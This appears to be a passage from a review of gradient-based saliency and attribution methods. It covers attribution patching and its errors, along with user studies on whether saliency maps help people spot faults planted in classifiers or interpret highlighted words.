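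Under one proposal, an attribution is faithful if it predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated error, and if the intervention is of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Gradients can fail the first condition, and deleting tokens or replacing them with zeros can fail the second.

Their alternative is Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked tokens. Because the model is used to seeing masks, they measure a token's importance by how much the output's score falls when a mask replaces it. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which built the model, and include Julius Adebayo, who led the original randomisation tests of saliency maps. They argue against gradients without offering an experiment, but the saturation example supports their argument. However, masking one token at a time can miss the importance of redundant words, such as "gorgeous" and "witty"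 in the film review.

Liu and colleagues don't reply to this argument directly, but they claim that success in the removal test implies that "local sensitivity is a reliable proxy for genuine causal relevance". Their results support the narrower claim that replacing tokens with large gradients by zeros has a much larger effect, on average, than replacing random ones. Madsen and colleagues require a comparison of the predicted and actual effects of individual tokens, which the test doesn't make. The results also depended on the choice of replacement. When padding tokens were used instead of zeros in Gemma-3 4B, the fall for plain gradients on stories shrank from 1.78 to 0.51.

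### The same estimate inside the network

Researchers also want to know which internal parts of a model produce an output. In activation patching, they run the model on two matched prompts that differ in one detail, such as a name. They then replace one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second and measure the change in an output M, such as the difference between two tokens' scores. This method intervenes on the model directly, but it requires a separate forward pass for each component.

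Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a component's activation changes from a to a + δ, the estimated effect is

∇_a M · δ

This is HotFlip's estimate for swapping a word, applied to an activation instead of an embedding.

Gradient-based estimates often match the effects of real interventions poorly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components and found an R² of 0.27. The slope of the best-fit line was 0.53, from which the paper infers that the estimate is about twice the true effect. But an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the slope would be about 0.52 even if both sets of effects had the same spread. The slope is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are consistently twice the true effects.

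Agreement between estimated and real effects also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.09) between the two in π0.5, a model that takes images and instructions and outputs robot actions. Changes to directions in the instructions had the largest positive estimated effect of any kind of change, but their real effect was negative.

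*AtP* (2024) identifies two ways the estimate misses important components. One is saturation in attention, where a weight close to 1 has almost no gradient even though a different activation could shift the attention elsewhere. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the layers after them. The other is cancellation between large positive and negative effects, which the paper addresses by randomly dropping parts of the backward pass. Even without these changes, attribution patching did better than the other approximations tested.

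Another remedy for saturation is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path between the two inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) both describe this variant as a correction for places where the gradient at a single point is close to zero.

Researchers had also suspected that layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations, made the gradient-based estimates inaccurate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by removing the step from GPT-2 Small and briefly retraining the model. The estimates were no more accurate than before, so other non-linear steps must cause the errors in that model.

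Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the error to curvature in the layers after the patched component. The leading part of the error is

½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. Take M(a) = 2a − a², and let a change from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0 is 2, so the estimate is 2, but the true effect is 1. The second derivative is −2, so the correction is −1 and the corrected estimate is exact.

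The correction takes one extra backward pass per component. Dividing its size by the size of the original estimate gives a warning score, here 0.5, that shows which components need correcting. Using only the component's own curvature made the estimates worse than no correction, with errors above 750%. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into several steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. A single correction can't fix full saturation, because the second derivative of a flat function is also zero, but later steps can reach a part of the function that isn't flat.

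*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a small number of real interventions to find how the estimates tend to be wrong, then corrects the estimates for other components or prompts. The paper warns that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee an accurate account of a circuit, a group of components that work together. When two components change at once, their effects can interact, and according to Zhang and Wang, the number of calculations needed to measure every interaction between pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

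## Do saliency maps help people judge a model or find its faults?

Even a faithful map is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. It might help them predict the model's output for a new input, notice when an output is wrong, find a feature that the model shouldn't rely on, or decide whether to trust the model. A map that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for another.

Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students plain gradient maps of 20 images from each of their three networks. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. High ratings would show that people like a map, but not that it helps them judge a model or find its faults.

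### Predicting outputs and noticing errors

To test whether saliency maps help people predict a model's output, researchers show participants some inputs with the model's outputs and maps, then ask what the model will output for new inputs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes several such experiments, including one with a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. Participants studied five images, then predicted the output for seven new ones. The maps came from several methods, including the plain gradients of Simonyan and colleagues. A control group saw uninformative maps, which made them worse at predicting the classifier's output than people who saw no maps.

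*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies the accuracy of the map directly. Its heatmaps are artificial rather than computed from gradients, and they overlap by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of a time series that determined a simulated AI's answer. This design can show how accurate a map must be to help people, which a comparison of existing methods cannot.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of many kinds of saliency map for images. Some studies found that maps helped, but more found no effect, and harm was not uncommon. Maps led people to infer that the AI was right and to agree with it even when its prediction was wrong or uncertain, so seeing a map can make people less likely to notice errors.

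*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model harmed clinicians' judgement and explanations did not offset the harm. The paper also proposes a stricter test, in which maps must reveal individual errors better than the model's own confidence does. Its maps come from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (a method based on removing inputs in many combinations), not from plain gradients.

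### Judging networks with planted faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can use saliency maps to recognise a faulty network. The 54 participants, recruited through a university mailing list, played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's labels and maps, and rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

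The team compared a normal classifier of ten breeds with four faulty cases:

- a network with random weights in its last layer
- a network trained on random labels
- a network trained on photographs in which each breed always had the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees
- the normal network applied to breeds it had never seen

The maps were plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. The table shows the average ratings for the normal network and the one trained with fixed backgrounds.

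| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Trained with fixed backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Participants firmly rejected the other three cases, with median ratings of 1 or 2 for the network trained on random labels. The great majority cited the network's wrong labels as their reason, not the maps. People who can tell a pug from a beagle can see such mistakes without a map.

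The fixed backgrounds were a better test of the maps because the photographs participants saw had the same backgrounds as the training images, so the labels presumably gave little sign of the fault. For every kind of map, most participants said it did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet some recommended the network, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants were unsure rather than convinced of a fault.

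Their overall conclusion, that people rely mainly on the labels, fits the other faults better than this one. Participants who saw plain gradients rated the network with fixed backgrounds an average of 1.5 points lower than the normal one, and those who saw SmoothGrad rated it 1.8 points lower. Some of that drop may have come from the strange photographs, since the experiment didn't compare the maps with labels alone. But participants who saw integrated gradients rated the faulty network no lower than the normal one. The difference in ratings between the three kinds of map was statistically significant (F = 15.9, p < 0.0001), so the maps probably did influence the decision.

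Adebayo and colleagues note that people might depend more on saliency maps when they can't check the labels themselves. Relying on them could help people find a fault in the model but also leave them with no protection against a misleading map.

### Faults that gradient maps exposed

In a separate experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The maps from plain gradients and most other methods emphasised the background, but this alone doesn't prove that the network relied on it.

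To test for the fault that the maps suggested, the team gave the network pictures of skies and bamboo forests without animals. It still chose the class that went with the background 97% of the time, which confirmed the fault.

A similar test in *Introduction to Computer Vision* put a marker in one corner of one class's training images. On test images with the marker, the brightest point of the gradient-based saliency map lay in that corner 96% of the time. The test again checked the map by changing the input, and the network's accuracy was 98% with the marker and 63% without it. On unmarked images, the brightest point still lay in the empty corner 56% of the time. This resembles the feature leakage that Shah and colleagues found with BlockMNIST.

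Neither experiment shows that a person would have found the fault unaided, because the researchers had planted it and knew where to look. Maps can also fail to show a fault. When Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the bird and dog training images, accuracy on new images was 88%, compared with 94% for the normal network. Yet the maps of a mislabelled image looked much the same whether the network had learned from the wrong label or the right one, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

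### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what the fault might be. They planted one of three signals (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes. They called a network faulty if its predictions for more than 85% of those images then switched to the class trained with the signal, and normal if, for every class and signal, fewer than 10% switched.

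They first measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the planted signal. The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM) for plain gradients on images that contain the tag.

| Images | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays of hands | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| X-rays of knees | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The faulty networks' maps marked the tag, but the normal networks' maps were almost as similar to the ideal map, and for dogs slightly more similar. A user who saw a bright tag could easily conclude that a network relies on the tag when it ignores it. The maps barely showed the blurred background even when the network relied on it, with similarities of 0.13 to 0.29.

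The study with people used SmoothGrad, not plain gradients. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The team warned only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible misleading signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, the results of TCAV (a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a user-named concept), or no explanation. The table shows the median ratings.

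| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. SmoothGrad lowered the faulty network's median rating to 3, from 4 without any explanation, but the difference was significant only for participants who had no warning. A rating of 3 indicates doubt and would not necessarily keep a faulty network out of use. TCAV can't find an unknown signal either, because the user has to think of the concept before testing it.

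Adebayo and colleagues advise using maps to check a specific suspicion. The user should choose images that contain the suspected signal and compute the map for the class that the signal indicates. The maps of normal networks also often marked the tag, so it would be safer to remove the signal as well and see whether the prediction changes.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common score for comparing different types of explanation on this task. It reaches a more optimistic conclusion, arguing that some types may be able to reveal unknown signals. The empty corner that lit up in the marker experiment also suggests that a map can contain a clue when the signal is absent, though the user would have to recognise it.

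### Real and random highlights in text

In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) tested plain gradients on text. They chose ten product and restaurant reviews and had a RoBERTa model classify each as positive or negative. In five reviews they highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores, and in the rest they highlighted random words from outside the top five. They asked 56 people whether the highlighted words strongly supported the classification.

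On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations (80%) and 2.59 of the five random ones (52%). If accepting a real explanation and rejecting a random one each count as correct, the average score was 6.43 out of 10. Rahimi and Jain don't report a significance test, but 56 people guessing independently would almost certainly average between 4.5 and 5.5. Participants could therefore tell real highlights from random ones to some extent, but they still accepted about half of the random ones. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who see a prediction invent a reason why the highlighted words would justify it.

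They also conclude that gradient highlights don't help people assess a model's accuracy, but the survey could not show this. They assumed all ten predictions were correct, so participants had no errors to find, and nobody saw the reviews without highlights. The scoring also rewards plausibility over faithfulness. If the model had relied on an odd word and the gradient had correctly marked it, a participant who objected would have lost a point.

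### How readers misread highlighted words

Readers may misread a saliency map even when its scores are right. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed each of 50 people 150 short sentences from English reviews, with every word shaded according to its supposed importance to a sentiment model. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores behind the shading were random, so any effect of a word's length or meaning on the ratings had to come from the reader.

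Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But participants rated words of about eight characters as more important than shorter words of the same shade, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They also gave higher ratings to words with strong sentiment, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected their own sense of a word's importance rather than its importance to the model's prediction. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important.

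The evidence for an effect, as measured by the F statistic, was much stronger for colour (729) than for word length (4.2) or sentiment (1.6), though all three effects were significant. Word length also mattered when 25 German speakers rated scores, again random, for a supposed fact-checking model, and in a third study, in which 60 people rated integrated gradients from a real sentiment model.

Neighbouring words can also change how important a highlighted word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, analysed ratings of Wikipedia sentences from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because readers treat "New York" as one unit. A strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase made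 the word seem less important. These effects were small compared with the effect of colour, with F statistics of 0.5 to 1.5 versus 581 for colour.

With SHAP scores, neighbouring words also affected the rating, but in a different way. The word to the right within a phrase, for instance, could raise or lower the rating, whereas with random scores it had no significant effect. Because the pattern depended on where the scores came from, it may differ again for plain gradients, which neither team tested.

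Changing the display can remove some of these distortions. In the third study by Schuff and colleagues, replacing the shading with bar charts eliminated the effect of word length. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of tools that identify fake reviews, the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, regardless of the scores behind it. A few valued it for quick reading. Participants asked for fewer highlights and for short notes on why each word mattered, but a gradient can't provide such explanations.
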